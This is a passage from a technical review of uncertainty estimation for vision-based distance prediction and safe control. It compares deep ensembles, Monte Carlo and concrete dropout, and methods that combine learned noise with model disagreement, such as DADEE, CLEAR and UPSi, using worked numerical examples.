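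To check the intervals, Li and colleagues recorded one separate 20-second drive. The true gap stayed within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, which they present as evidence that the method quantifies its uncertainty well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because calibrated Gaussian intervals of that width should contain the true gap only about 68% of the time. Ten independent errors would all fall inside them with a probability of just 2%, so the intervals were probably too wide. But successive frames share much of their error, so 20 seconds may amount to only a few independent tests, and they report no coverage figure that would settle the question.

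In the same drive, the six networks disagreed strongly at long range, where the lead car is too small to resolve and well-trained networks should agree. This makes it harder to treat disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. It makes little difference to the controller, because the combined variance rises whichever kind of uncertainty the disagreement reflects.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues chose 56 speed profiles from recordings of German motorway traffic in which the lead vehicle's speed varied a lot (standard deviation above 4 m/s) and replayed them in the simulator. Every run began with the following car 5 m behind and going 5 m/s faster, one second from a collision if neither car changed speed. The controller restored a safe gap within four seconds. Time to collision was above four seconds for most of the simulated time, and most of the moments below two seconds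 came from the deliberately dangerous start.

These are good results for the whole system, but they are less informative about the error bars, because the lead car and the weather were the same as in training. Also, no run used a single network, dropout or a controller that ignores the variance, so the 56 cases are not evidence that the ensemble made the car safer.

The controller's loose chance constraint also limits what the error bars can do. With the paper's formulas for how uncertainty grows, the 15 m requirement plus the margin comes to:

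| Time ahead | Allowed chance of violation | Margin in standard deviations | Required gap if the current standard deviation is 0.8 m | Required gap if it is 2.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 | +0.84 | 16.17 m | 18.50 m |
| 2 s | 0.4 | +0.25 | 15.54 m | 16.61 m |
| 3 s | 0.6 | −0.25 | 14.16 m | 12.49 m |

In the last row the effect of uncertainty is backwards, because tripling the standard deviation lets the plan bring the car 1.67 m closer. This loosens the three-second constraint, which steady braking can influence most, since braking at 1 m/s² adds 4.5 m to the gap after three seconds but only 0.5 m after one. The one-second constraint still tightens by 2.33 m, and the controller replans every half second, so greater uncertainty can still slow the car. Capping the allowed chance at 0.5 would remove the backwards effect.

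Overestimating uncertainty is therefore not always safe here. Suppose the predicted standard deviations are twice the real ones and the plan is exactly at its limits. The real chance of falling short of 15 m is then 4.6% at one second, below the 20% limit, but 69% at three seconds, above the 60% limit.

The unfamiliar case, a red fire truck in heavy rain at sunset, is a single run. The predicted variance was large, and the car slowed to below its set speed. This is the behaviour that supporters of ensembles hope for. Since the vehicle, the light and the rain all changed at once, the run cannot show which of them raised the variance. It also leaves open whether the rise came from disagreement or from the learned variances, and whether one network with a variance head would have reacted the same way. Li and colleagues deserve credit for testing an unfamiliar input in a closed loop at all, but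 one run is an illustration. (A successor to the study adds conformal prediction.)

### Other uses in planning

*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) reports a stronger comparison, though of a different kind. An ensemble of three networks with variance heads predicts where pedestrians will walk, and a predictive controller steers a simulated robot around them. When the controller used only the predicted positions, the minimum distance to a pedestrian was −0.14 m, which is a collision. When it also used the variance, the minimum was 0.92 m, but the path was 0.86 m longer and the journey took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. This supports giving the controller some estimate of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the estimate has to come from an ensemble.

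Nayak and Eskandarian also found that, with the same ensemble, the results depended strongly on the constraint. Over five runs, a control barrier function got the robot to its goal every time, with a minimum distance of 1.03 m. A chance constraint kept the robot at least 2.25 m away but got it to the goal in only 60% of runs.

Designers can also use the members' outputs directly, without the Gaussian. In *Safe and Efficient Path Planning under Uncertainty via Deep Collision Probability Fields*, Herrmann, Zach and colleagues (2024) train several networks to estimate the probability of a collision and let the planner use their mean, their maximum or an upper 95% bound. For a predicted gap, the equivalent of the maximum would be the members' shortest estimate, which is 15 m in the truck example above.

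*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement during training instead of on the road. It trains five networks to copy an expert's steering and speed, then rewards a separate driving policy for actions on which the five agree and penalises it where they differ. The five train for 2,000 passes without early stopping, so that they fit the demonstrations closely but still differ elsewhere. Each gets its own bagged sample, contrary to the advice of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The finished policy is a single network, which avoids the usual objection that ensembles require running several networks.

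### Cost and cheaper versions

The objection is that five networks need five times the computation, memory and storage of one, both in training and on the vehicle. *Mimir* (2025), a system for planning a car's path, cites the resources needed to deploy several models as a drawback of ensembles. If a depth network takes 150 ms per image, running five in sequence takes 750 ms, which is too long for a controller that replans every 500 ms. Three in sequence would fit, at 450 ms, as would five in parallel on five times the hardware.

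After the first few members, adding more improves an ensemble's predictions only slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a negative log-likelihood of 0.959 for one network, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten, so five networks gave 88% of the gain from ten. Those figures describe the averaged prediction, but a safety margin depends on the spread, and five members are a small sample for estimating it. If the estimates of all possible members followed a Gaussian, the standard deviation of five of them would be less than half the true value on about 13% of images, compared with about 2% for ten.

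Several cheaper versions share weights between members. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review them and find the same weakness in most:

- BatchEnsemble keeps one large weight matrix and gives each member two short vectors that rescale it. In 2026 Zamyatin and colleagues found its members nearly identical in their predictions.
- Snapshot ensembles save several checkpoints from one training run. They usually stay in one basin.
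- Sub-ensembles share the early layers and duplicate only the later ones.
- Masksembles switch off fixed, overlapping sets of units, which puts them between dropout and separate networks.

Sharing layers makes an ensemble less useful on unfamiliar inputs. If the shared layers turn a fire truck into the same internal features as a saloon car, the later branches will disagree no more than they would for a saloon. The versions that need the least computation save it by removing the differences between members that made the ensemble useful.

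*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between a single depth network's predictions for the same place from successive viewpoints. Combined with a learned variance, this gave a calibration error 24–28% lower than an ensemble's on 100 unfamiliar indoor sequences, using 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory. It runs at 30 images per second on a miniature robot's small processor. This is the most direct challenge to ensembles on energy and memory use, because it concerns predicted depth and unfamiliar scenes. A moving lead car would be harder than a room because its actual distance changes between views.

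Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but say the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. They also cite work that recovered much of the benefit with less computation. A fair comparison would recalibrate the single network and the ensemble on the same held-out data.

### Members that agree and are wrong

The more serious objection is that ensemble members can agree and still be wrong. Their disagreement shrinks as data accumulate, and variance heads compensate for that, but nothing in the method accounts for an error that all members share.

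A network that relies on height and was trained only on saloons 1.5 m tall will estimate that a trailer 0.75 m tall and 9 m away is 18 m away. If all five members of an ensemble rely on height, they agree on 18 m, the spread stays small and the car carries on towards the trailer. If some members relied on the tyres instead, the estimates would differ and the car would slow down. Different random starts make this variety more likely but do not guarantee it. Using six different image networks, as Li and colleagues did, should help further, but all six learned from one saloon. Training on another vehicle as well might have helped more than adding another architecture.

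Hidden objects can cause the same failure. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble to predict what a simulated car will observe next, and warns that a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement among the ensemble's members if the visible part of the scene is easy to predict.

When an ensemble predicts several steps ahead, there is a further risk that its members will agree on a wrong prediction. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes earlier work on robots that plan inside a learned model of their surroundings, where each predicted state becomes the input for the next. Over a long sequence, the predictions drifted towards situations that the training data covered well, where the members agreed more and more while the predicted course moved further from what would really have happened. A cruise controller like Li and colleagues' avoids this particular problem because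 its ensemble estimates only the present gap, and it computes future gaps with simple equations of motion.

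## The case for Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread of predictions from a single trained network, so it avoids the main drawback of an ensemble, which is having to train several. Engineers often use dropout during training anyway, because switching off random units stops a network from relying too heavily on any one of them. They normally disable dropout once training ends, but for Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on.

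Monte Carlo dropout can take much less computing time than a deep ensemble. In *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories*, Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025) took about three hours to train 50 networks that predict how particles drift in a flow. With dropout layers added and no other change, one network produced 50 samples for each of 225 paths in under 400 milliseconds. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) used one training run for dropout and ten for an ensemble.

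A single network is especially convenient for a robot that keeps learning while it moves. In *Toward Verifiable Real-Time Obstacle Motion Prediction for Dynamic Collision Avoidance* (Kurtz and Lin, 2018), a simulated drone continually retrains a network to predict where moving obstacles will go next. The spread of the dropout samples sets the size of the regions that the drone has to avoid.

### The procedure

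Let p be the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is silenced. (Some papers use p for the probability of keeping it.) The usual version has four steps:

1. For each training example, the software draws a random mask that sets each unit to zero with probability p. It divides the remaining values by 1 − p, which keeps the average signal the same.
2. It updates the weights as usual, using the same mask to calculate the gradients.
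3. On the road, it runs each image through the network T times, with a new mask each time.
4. The mean of the T distances is the prediction, and their variance is the square of the uncertainty.

If ŷₜ is the distance from pass t, then

μ = (1/T)·Σ ŷₜ and σ² = (1/T)·Σ (ŷₜ − μ)²

Suppose five passes give 17.2, 17.6, 18.0, 18.4 and 18.8 m. The mean is 18 m, the standard deviation 0.57 m and the one-sided 95% margin 0.93 m. The lower bound is 17.07 m, so a car that needs 16.5 m may proceed.

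The forward passes do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Layers before the first dropout layer give the same output every time and need to run only once. Using dropout in only the last few layers therefore adds little computation, but the spread of the predictions then reflects uncertainty about those layers alone.

### The Bayesian argument

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the method its theoretical basis. A Bayesian neural network has a distribution of plausible weights instead of one best set. The data update this distribution from a prior to a posterior. Predictions made with different draws from the posterior vary more where the data do less to determine the answer.

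Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. This is equivalent to minimising

−(average log-likelihood of the data under q) + (distance from q to the prior)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

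Gal and Ghahramani define q by randomly setting columns of a trained weight matrix to zero, so drawing from q is the same as drawing a dropout mask. With one mask per training example, the first term becomes the ordinary training loss under dropout, and the second approximately becomes weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. Anyone who trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already carried out the approximation, and only has to keep applying random masks at prediction time to use it. More precisely, Gal and Ghahramani show that the network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a stack of the Gaussian processes that some cautious controllers use.

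On ten standard regression data sets, dropout had a better likelihood than two methods designed for Bayesian networks. However, the predicted variance included both the dropout spread and a constant noise term, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data. When they removed dropout on the Boston house prices, the negative log-likelihood rose only from 2.46 to 2.59, so the good likelihood was probably due mostly to the constant term.

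Le Folgoc, Martinez Manzanera and colleagues (2021) question whether dropout has the properties that approximate Bayesian inference needs, and Li, Ouermi and colleagues add that real networks often do not meet the assumptions of the Bayesian derivation of dropout. Variational inference finds the distribution in a chosen family that is closest to the true posterior, but even that distribution may be far from it. Still, a controller needs an interval that contains the true distance often enough, whether or not the interval is Bayesian, and engineers can measure how often it does.

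### The spread of one layer

The last layer of a distance network typically adds up weighted inputs. With scaled dropout its output is

ŷ = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ·zᵢ/(1 − p)

where zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The variance of zᵢ is p(1 − p), so the variance of zᵢ/(1 − p) is p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, which means that the variances of the terms add up:

Var(ŷ) = p/(1 − p) · Σ (wᵢ·xᵢ)²

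The factor p/(1 − p) is 1/9 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same weights therefore multiplies the variance by nine and the width of the interval by three. Suppose 100 inputs each contribute 0.18 m to a predicted gap of 18 m, so that the squares add up to 3.24 m²:

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation | One-sided 95% margin | Lower bound on the gap |
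|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 m | 0.99 m | 17.01 m |
| 0.5 | 1.8 m | 2.96 m | 15.04 m |

A car that needs 16.5 m proceeds in the first case and slows down in the second, although the image and the weights are the same.

If the intervals from Monte Carlo dropout are too narrow, an engineer can widen them by raising the dropout rate, without retraining the network. Supporters can count this as an advantage, but the width then depends on the engineer's choice of rate and has little to do with what the network has learned.

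A higher dropout rate during training can also make the predictions worse. When Li, Ouermi and colleagues put dropout after every layer, the average error rose from 0.027 at a rate of 0.001 to 0.034 at a rate of 0.1. They chose 0.001 to protect accuracy. If the weights were the same at both rates, the intervals would be about ten times narrower at 0.001 than at 0.1.

Changing the dropout rate before training may have much less effect on the width of the intervals, because the weights adapt. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on measurements of carbon dioxide in the air. If the weights are equal, the formula predicts intervals 50% wider at 0.2 than at 0.1. The 0.2 networks started with more uncertainty, but by the end of training the uncertainty at the two rates was almost indistinguishable.

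In the same experiment, the spread depended on the architecture. Far from the data, it kept growing in ReLU networks, whose units can output arbitrarily large values, but stayed bounded in tanh networks, whose units level off. This fits the formula, in which the spread depends on the size of the contributions wᵢ·xᵢ, so an unfamiliar vehicle widens the interval only if it makes those contributions larger.

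### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. The main objection to dropout is that a fixed dropout rate gives no reason to expect this. Osband raised the objection in a 2016 note, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gave a short proof. Training minimises the average loss over the data set, so copying every example a hundred times changes neither the average nor the best weights. Because the dropout rate is fixed, the spread of the predictions stays the same too. A Bayesian calculation would count the copies as new measurements, and a hundred independent measurements of one quantity reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth.

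Osband and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but the reasoning extends to real data. Adding more examples of the same kind to a large data set hardly changes the average loss, so it hardly changes the best weights.

*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, works through the case of linear regression, where the average squared error under dropout splits into two parts:

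(y − μ)² + Var(ŷ)

Training therefore penalises the spread directly. Suppose the true gap is 18 m and the whole prediction comes from one input that contributes m metres. At a dropout rate of 0.1, training minimises (18 − m)² + m²/9. The minimum is at m = 16.2, with a standard deviation of 5.4 m, and more training images would change neither number. In this example, the spread depends on the number of inputs. If 100 interchangeable inputs contribute equally, the best prediction is 17.98 m and the standard deviation falls to 0.60 m. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation would be 0.06 m.

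The dropout variance fell towards zero as training data increased in Ataei and Dhiman's experiments, which used a fixed dropout rate of 20%. It also fell in Kendall and Gal's depth network.

Training can produce this result without contradicting the proof, which is about the best possible weights. Because the loss penalises the spread, training favours weights that divide a prediction among many units. It can also push tanh units, which Ataei and Dhiman used, to where their output levels off, so that losing one input changes almost nothing. Both adjustments take time. Ataei and Dhiman trained for 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 20. If they kept these settings as the data set grew, ten times the data also meant ten times as many weight updates. A network that trains longer gets closer to the best weights, where the small remaining spread could look like zero on a graph.

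Ataei and Dhiman explain the fall with the central limit theorem, which is about averages of many independent values. It does not obviously apply to a spread that comes from random dropout masks.

Osband had also noticed the shrinking. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which he wrote with three colleagues, criticizes dropout because its uncertainty falls to almost nothing wherever there are data. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) warns that the thinned-out networks can become almost identical, and keeps the dropout rate at 0.5 in its video-game agents to counteract this.

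With a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions often shrinks in practice, though this is not guaranteed. Neither fact is reassuring for a controller. The spread can shrink because the network is wide or has trained for a long time, and it can approach zero while the images are still noisy.

### Learning the rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. With a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data. In their method, each layer learns its own rate during training.

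The difficulty is that a mask contains only zeros and ones, so the loss has no usable derivative with respect to p. Concrete dropout replaces the all-or-nothing decision with a smooth one:

d = sigmoid([log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)]/t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant such as 0.1. The software multiplies the unit's output by 1 − d. At a dropout rate of p = 0.1, drawing u = 0.95 gives d = 0.999, which reduces the output to almost zero, while u = 0.5 gives a d of almost zero, which leaves the output nearly unchanged. Most draws give a d close to 0 or 1, and a small change in p now causes a small change in the loss.

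The data alone would drive the rate towards zero, because dropout adds to the squared error. A regulariser pushes the other way. For a layer with K inputs, it subtracts K·H(p) from the total loss, where

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

is the entropy of the mask, which is highest at p = 0.5. The error term grows with the number of examples N, but the entropy term does not, so the data gradually win.

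Take a single layer with 100 inputs and fixed weights, and suppose that the squared contributions add up to 0.2 m² on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m. Leaving out the small penalty on the weights, the best rate satisfies

N·0.2/(2·(1 − p)²) = 100·log((1 − p)/p)

| Training examples | Learned rate | Standard deviation from dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.21 m |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.14 m |
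| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 m |

Real networks may respond more slowly because they are larger and their weights also change. Gal and colleagues fitted a straight line to between 10 and 10,000 noisy points, using layers of 1,024 units. As the number of points grew, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread fell with them. This largely answers Osband's objection. Osband and colleagues agree that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but note that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

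The regulariser keeps the dropout rate from collapsing when data are scarce, but it does not guarantee coverage, because no term in the loss measures whether 95% intervals contain 95% of the true distances on new images. Minimising the loss can even select the wrong rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, the loss was lower with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout had the better likelihood on test data. With a different assumed noise level, the loss and the test likelihood agreed.

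Engineers still have to choose the regulariser's weight. In theory, the weight depends on the noise level and the number of examples, but Chavare fixed it at 0.001, so the learned dropout rates partly reflect that choice.

The measured benefits of concrete dropout are mixed. On photographs of road scenes, it improved calibration and raised the accuracy score from 67.2 to 67.4. On standard regression data, after a final adjustment of the noise level, it improved the negative log-likelihood from 1.48 to 0.84 for the energy use of buildings but worsened it from 2.70 to 2.81 for protein structure. Its clearest advantage is that it replaces a search over many dropout rates, each of which needs a full training run.

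### Sampling noise and fixed masks

Every pass uses a new random mask, so two identical images can get different intervals. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for most of their graphs and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate, but an estimate that is reasonable for a graph may still be too noisy for a controller.

Suppose that with unlimited passes the network would give a mean of 18 m and a standard deviation of 0.8 m. The lower bound is then 16.68 m, and a car that needs 16.5 m should proceed. If the passes follow a Gaussian, the result with fewer passes is:

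| Passes per image | Typical variation of the lower bound | How often the car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 m | 23% |
| 50 | 0.17 m | 12% |

With five passes, a cruise controller that replans every half second would keep changing its decision about the same gap. The intervals would also be too narrow on average, because the formula for σ² underestimates variance when the sample is small. The estimated standard deviation averages only 0.67 m.

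Ataei and Dhiman used five passes and measured how much the variance changed when they altered the input slightly. Dropout was one of the two most sensitive methods they tested, which they attribute to the redrawn masks. This is a particular problem for controllers that query a network many times while searching for the best command, because the search may follow random variation instead of a real difference in risk.

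MC-DropF draws the dropout masks once and reuses them for every input, instead of drawing new ones each time. Identical images therefore get identical intervals, and the intervals for slightly different images no longer vary because of new masks. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive and get the same decisions, which makes faults easier to trace.

However, fixing the masks makes the sampling error permanent. If five masks happen to produce predictions that are too similar for a certain kind of vehicle, the interval will be too narrow every time that kind of vehicle appears. With redrawn masks, the controller could average the variance over ten similar frames and so use 50 different masks instead of the same five. With fixed masks, the method becomes a small ensemble whose members share their weights and vary less than separately trained networks. Using more fixed masks reduces the problem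 but takes more computation.

Kurtz and Lin also reuse masks, but they do it so that each pass represents a single consistent network. Their network reads a sequence of past positions and keeps one mask for the whole sequence. The next pass gets a new mask, so the sampling noise between predictions remains.

### The missing noise term

The spread of the passes does not include noise in the data. Gal and Ghahramani's full formula adds a constant variance for this noise, but users often leave it out, as Ataei and Dhiman did. Even with the constant, the estimated noise would be the same at 5 m as at 25 m, although a one-pixel error matters far more at 25 m.

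A variance head estimates the noise for each image separately. Gal and colleagues combined dropout with a learned noise variance in a straight-line experiment. As the amount of data grew, the spread of the dropout predictions fell and the learned noise approached its true standard deviation of 1, so the total uncertainty levelled off rather than falling to zero.

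## The case for adding learned noise and model disagreement

A distance network may misjudge the distance to a red fire truck in heavy rain because raindrops hide part of the image and because the training set contained no fire trucks. A variance head can learn the effect of rain from other rainy images, but not the effect of an unfamiliar truck. Separately trained networks may disagree about the truck's distance, but their disagreement does not include the noise from the rain. A safety margin based on only one of these estimates leaves out the other source of error.

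Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both estimate epistemic uncertainty, so a controller needs only one of them alongside the variance head. Ataei and Dhiman's measurements fit this view. On their toy curve, the network that learned to predict squared errors was the best calibrated of the neural methods near the training data, and the anchored ensemble was the best calibrated away from it.

### One formula for ensembles and dropout

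Suppose M networks each output a mean μᵢ and a noise variance σᵢ². Pick one of them at random and draw a distance from its Gaussian. The average square of such a distance is (1/M)·Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the overall mean μ gives the variance:

σ² = (1/M)·Σ σᵢ² + (1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − μ)²

This is the law of total variance. The first term is the average predicted noise variance and the second is the variance of the predicted means.

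The M outputs can come from the members of an ensemble or from M dropout passes through one network with a variance head, because the derivation does not depend on their source. Kendall and Gal used the split for dropout, and *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) extended it to ensembles and other methods that produce several predictions.

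Suppose five ensemble members predict gaps of 17.0, 17.6, 18.0, 18.4 and 19.0 m, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.8 m, and the car needs 16.5 m of clearance. The mean prediction is 18 m. The noise variance is 0.64 m² and the variance of the means is 0.46 m², so the total variance is 1.10 m².

| Uncertainty in the margin | Standard deviation | One-sided 95% lower bound | Calculated chance of a gap under 16.5 m | Decision |
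|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.80 m | 16.68 m | 3.0% | Proceed |
| Disagreement only | 0.68 m | 16.88 m | 1.4% | Proceed |
| Both | 1.05 m | 16.27 m | 7.7% | Slow down |

Only the sum stops the car. The same five pairs of numbers from dropout passes would give the same result.

The table treats the combined prediction as a single Gaussian, although it is a mixture of five. Here that makes almost no difference, because the exact mixture also has 5.0% of its probability below 16.27 m. The error is larger if the members' predictions fall into two separate groups. If half predict 9 m and half predict 18 m, the Gaussian lower bound is 6.0 m and the exact one is 8.0 m, so the approximation is too cautious.

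### The DADEE algorithm

Ataei and Dhiman built their estimator, Direct Aleatoric with Deep Epistemic Ensembles (DADEE), from the best method of each kind on their toy curve. It works as follows:

1. Train L networks as an anchored ensemble, each pulled towards its own random anchor weights.
2. For every training example, average the L predictions and record the squared error of that average.
3. Train one more network, v(x), to predict these squared errors.
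4. For a new input, output the average prediction and the variance v(x) + (1/(L − 1))·Σ (μᵢ − μ)².

An ensemble with five members requires six networks, five to predict the distance and one to predict the noise variance v(x). Where data are plentiful, the five predictions are close together and v(x) provides the noise estimate. Far from the data, v(x) is unreliable, but the anchors keep the five predictions different, so their spread still indicates uncertainty.

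The divisor L − 1 corrects for the small number of members. In the example above it raises the variance of the means from 0.46 to 0.58 m², which lowers the bound from 16.27 to 16.18 m.

Adding the learned noise and the model disagreement can count some error twice. If the average prediction is 0.5 m off for a certain kind of image and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 m, the mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89 m². The error network learns this full value, and the algorithm then adds the disagreement, which may reflect the same 0.5 m. Double counting makes the interval too wide, which is usually safer than making it too narrow.

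More seriously, nothing in the published procedure keeps v(x) positive. If v(x) extrapolated to −0.3 m² for a fire truck, it would cancel about half of the 0.58 m² of disagreement, and the lower bound would rise to 17.13 m. An exponential output, as in Nix and Weigend's network, would keep v(x) positive.

DADEE was the best calibrated overall of the neural methods on the toy curve. In a robot simulation, it had a lower error rate than either of its parts alone at three of five risk levels.

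### Fitting the weights

DADEE and the total variance formula give both parts a weight of one. This is right only if both estimates have the right scale, and neither does reliably: learned variances can collapse, and the spread of an anchored ensemble can be half of what it should be. CLEAR, the method of Azizi and colleagues, therefore fits two weights on held-out data. Its interval is

prediction ± (γ₁·a + γ₂·e)

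where a is a half-width from a noise model and e is a half-width from an ensemble. CLEAR adds widths instead of variances, which is more cautious at equal weights. In the example with five members, the margins of 1.32 m and 1.12 m add up to 2.44 m, compared with 1.73 m from the total variance.

The fitting procedure tries more than 4,000 ratios λ = γ₂/γ₁ between 0 and 100. For each ratio, it finds the smallest γ₁ at which the intervals contain the required share of held-out cases. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

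Azizi and colleagues tested CLEAR on 17 regression data sets at 95% coverage. Combining a deep ensemble with a neural noise model gave intervals that were, on average, 28.6% narrower than the ensemble's alone and 13.4% narrower than the noise model's alone, after adjustment to equal coverage. In their main experiments, which used a different kind of ensemble and fitted the noise to residuals, the noise model alone gave intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's. A second source of uncertainty can add little when the first is good and the test cases resemble the training data.

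The fitted weights varied a lot. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the ratio of the ensemble's weighted contribution to the noise model's was 0.03 when the models used only two features of each house, 7.7 when they used all the features, and 250 when they used all the features but only a fifth of the data. In the last case λ was 100, the highest value the search allowed, so the best ratio may have been higher.

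This is a strong argument against assuming equal weights, though Azizi and colleagues also report that fixing one weight could slightly improve results for a user who already knew the balance. They warn that the two weights can overfit a small held-out set; theirs had at least 150 cases.

For a vehicle, the bigger problem is that the held-out images may contain little information about λ. Suppose they all resemble an ordinary image with a noise deviation of 0.8 m and a disagreement of 0.14 m. Any λ can then produce the same interval widths on those images, and so the same quantile loss. But the margins for a truck on which the members disagree by 2 m would be very different:

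| Ratio λ | Margin on an ordinary image | Margin for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 4.6 m |
| 5 | 1.5 m | 11.1 m |

The weight given to model disagreement matters most for unfamiliar inputs, where ordinary held-out data are least useful for setting it. Engineers who fit the weights should therefore include some unusual vehicles and weather in the held-out set.

### Controllers that use the two parts for different decisions

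Several recent controllers use probabilistic ensembles but do not add learned noise and model disagreement together. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, use such ensembles to adjust how cautious a control barrier function is. With α(h) = k·h and 1.5 m to spare, cutting k from 0.5 to 0.1 per second lowers a car's maximum closing speed from 0.75 to 0.15 m/s. A low k can make a robot move slowly or take detours. A high k lets it approach quickly, but may later require harder braking than the machine can deliver.

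Their method samples many values of k around the current one. For each value, four networks with variance heads predict how close the robot would come to violating its constraints over a short horizon, and how long it would spend almost standing still. The method then makes three choices:

- It rejects values of k on which the networks disagree too much. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from 200,000 simulated trajectories so that about 95% of familiar trajectories pass.
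- It rejects values for which any network predicts too much risk in the worst 1% of outcomes. For a Gaussian, this means adding 2.67 noise deviations to the predicted risk.
- It picks the remaining value with the least predicted time at low speed.

Checking every network separately is stricter than averaging. In the distance example, the lowest prediction from any network is 17.0 m, and that network's 95% lower bound is 15.68 m. Adding learned noise and model disagreement gives a higher bound of 16.27 m.

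Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four simulated machines, with 24 to 60 obstacles. With their method, the machines reached the goal in 93.4% to 99.7% of trials and never collided. With fixed values of k, they reached it in 46.4% at best. On one machine, a three-dimensional quadrotor, an existing method that optimises k without a learned model had a 93.1% success rate and no collisions.

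These trials support adapting k, but they don't show how much the uncertainty checks contributed, because no trial removed either check or replaced the four networks with one. The 95% figure limits how often the first check rejects familiar situations, but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones it catches. If no value of k passes, the controller gradually lowers k, which Kim and colleagues say carries no safety guarantee.

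In *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation*, Sun, Diao and colleagues (2025) apply similar checks to the next waypoint of a robot moving through a crowd, but they preset the disagreement threshold instead of calibrating it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. Its filter, UPSi, checks the commands of a robot that is learning by trial and error. If a command could lead to a constraint violation within the next 9 to 15 time steps, UPSi replaces it with the closest command it predicts to be safe. Five networks with variance heads predict the robot's motion. The learned noise sets the width of a tube around the predicted path, and the whole tube must stay within the constraints.

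Disagreement does not widen this tube. It determines whether the filter may trust the model at all, through the ratio

G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

which must stay above a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the robot. The five distance predictions above give G = 0.58, so UPSi would look for a different plan. With a noise deviation of 0.8 m and a threshold of 0.9, the members' means could have a standard deviation of at most 0.27 m.

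Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the robot can reach if the networks never underestimate the noise and have negligible bias wherever G is high enough, and if engineers know certain constants of the robot's motion. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the tube. The version they used during learning calculates the tube more simply and checks G only along its centre, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. After tuning, the drone's tube corresponded to a probability level of only 40%.

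They compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble but sets no limit on disagreement. UPSi had fewer constraint violations during learning, and it failed less often to find a valid plan:

| Simulated system | Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | Steps without a valid plan, XMPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.75% | 7.15% |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% |

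This is better evidence for using disagreement as a separate check, because both filters have ensembles with variance heads. It isn't conclusive, since the filters also differ in how they calculate the tube and solve the planning problem. UPSi is also far too slow for a real drone, since each plan took 10 to 26 seconds. Neither UPSi nor the adaptive barrier method predicts distances from images, so their results apply to a cruise controller only by analogy.

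### How cleanly the parts separate

Using learned noise and model disagreement for different decisions makes sense only if each measures what its name suggests. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested this on a wavy curve whose noise grows with x. They trained models on x from 0 to 10 and tested them on x from 10 to 15, where the true standard deviation of the noise rises by 50%. The ensemble predicted constant noise there, while a single network with a variance head correctly predicted rising noise. Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty even on the training data. The researchers still rated ensembles best overall at separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but concluded that noise estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

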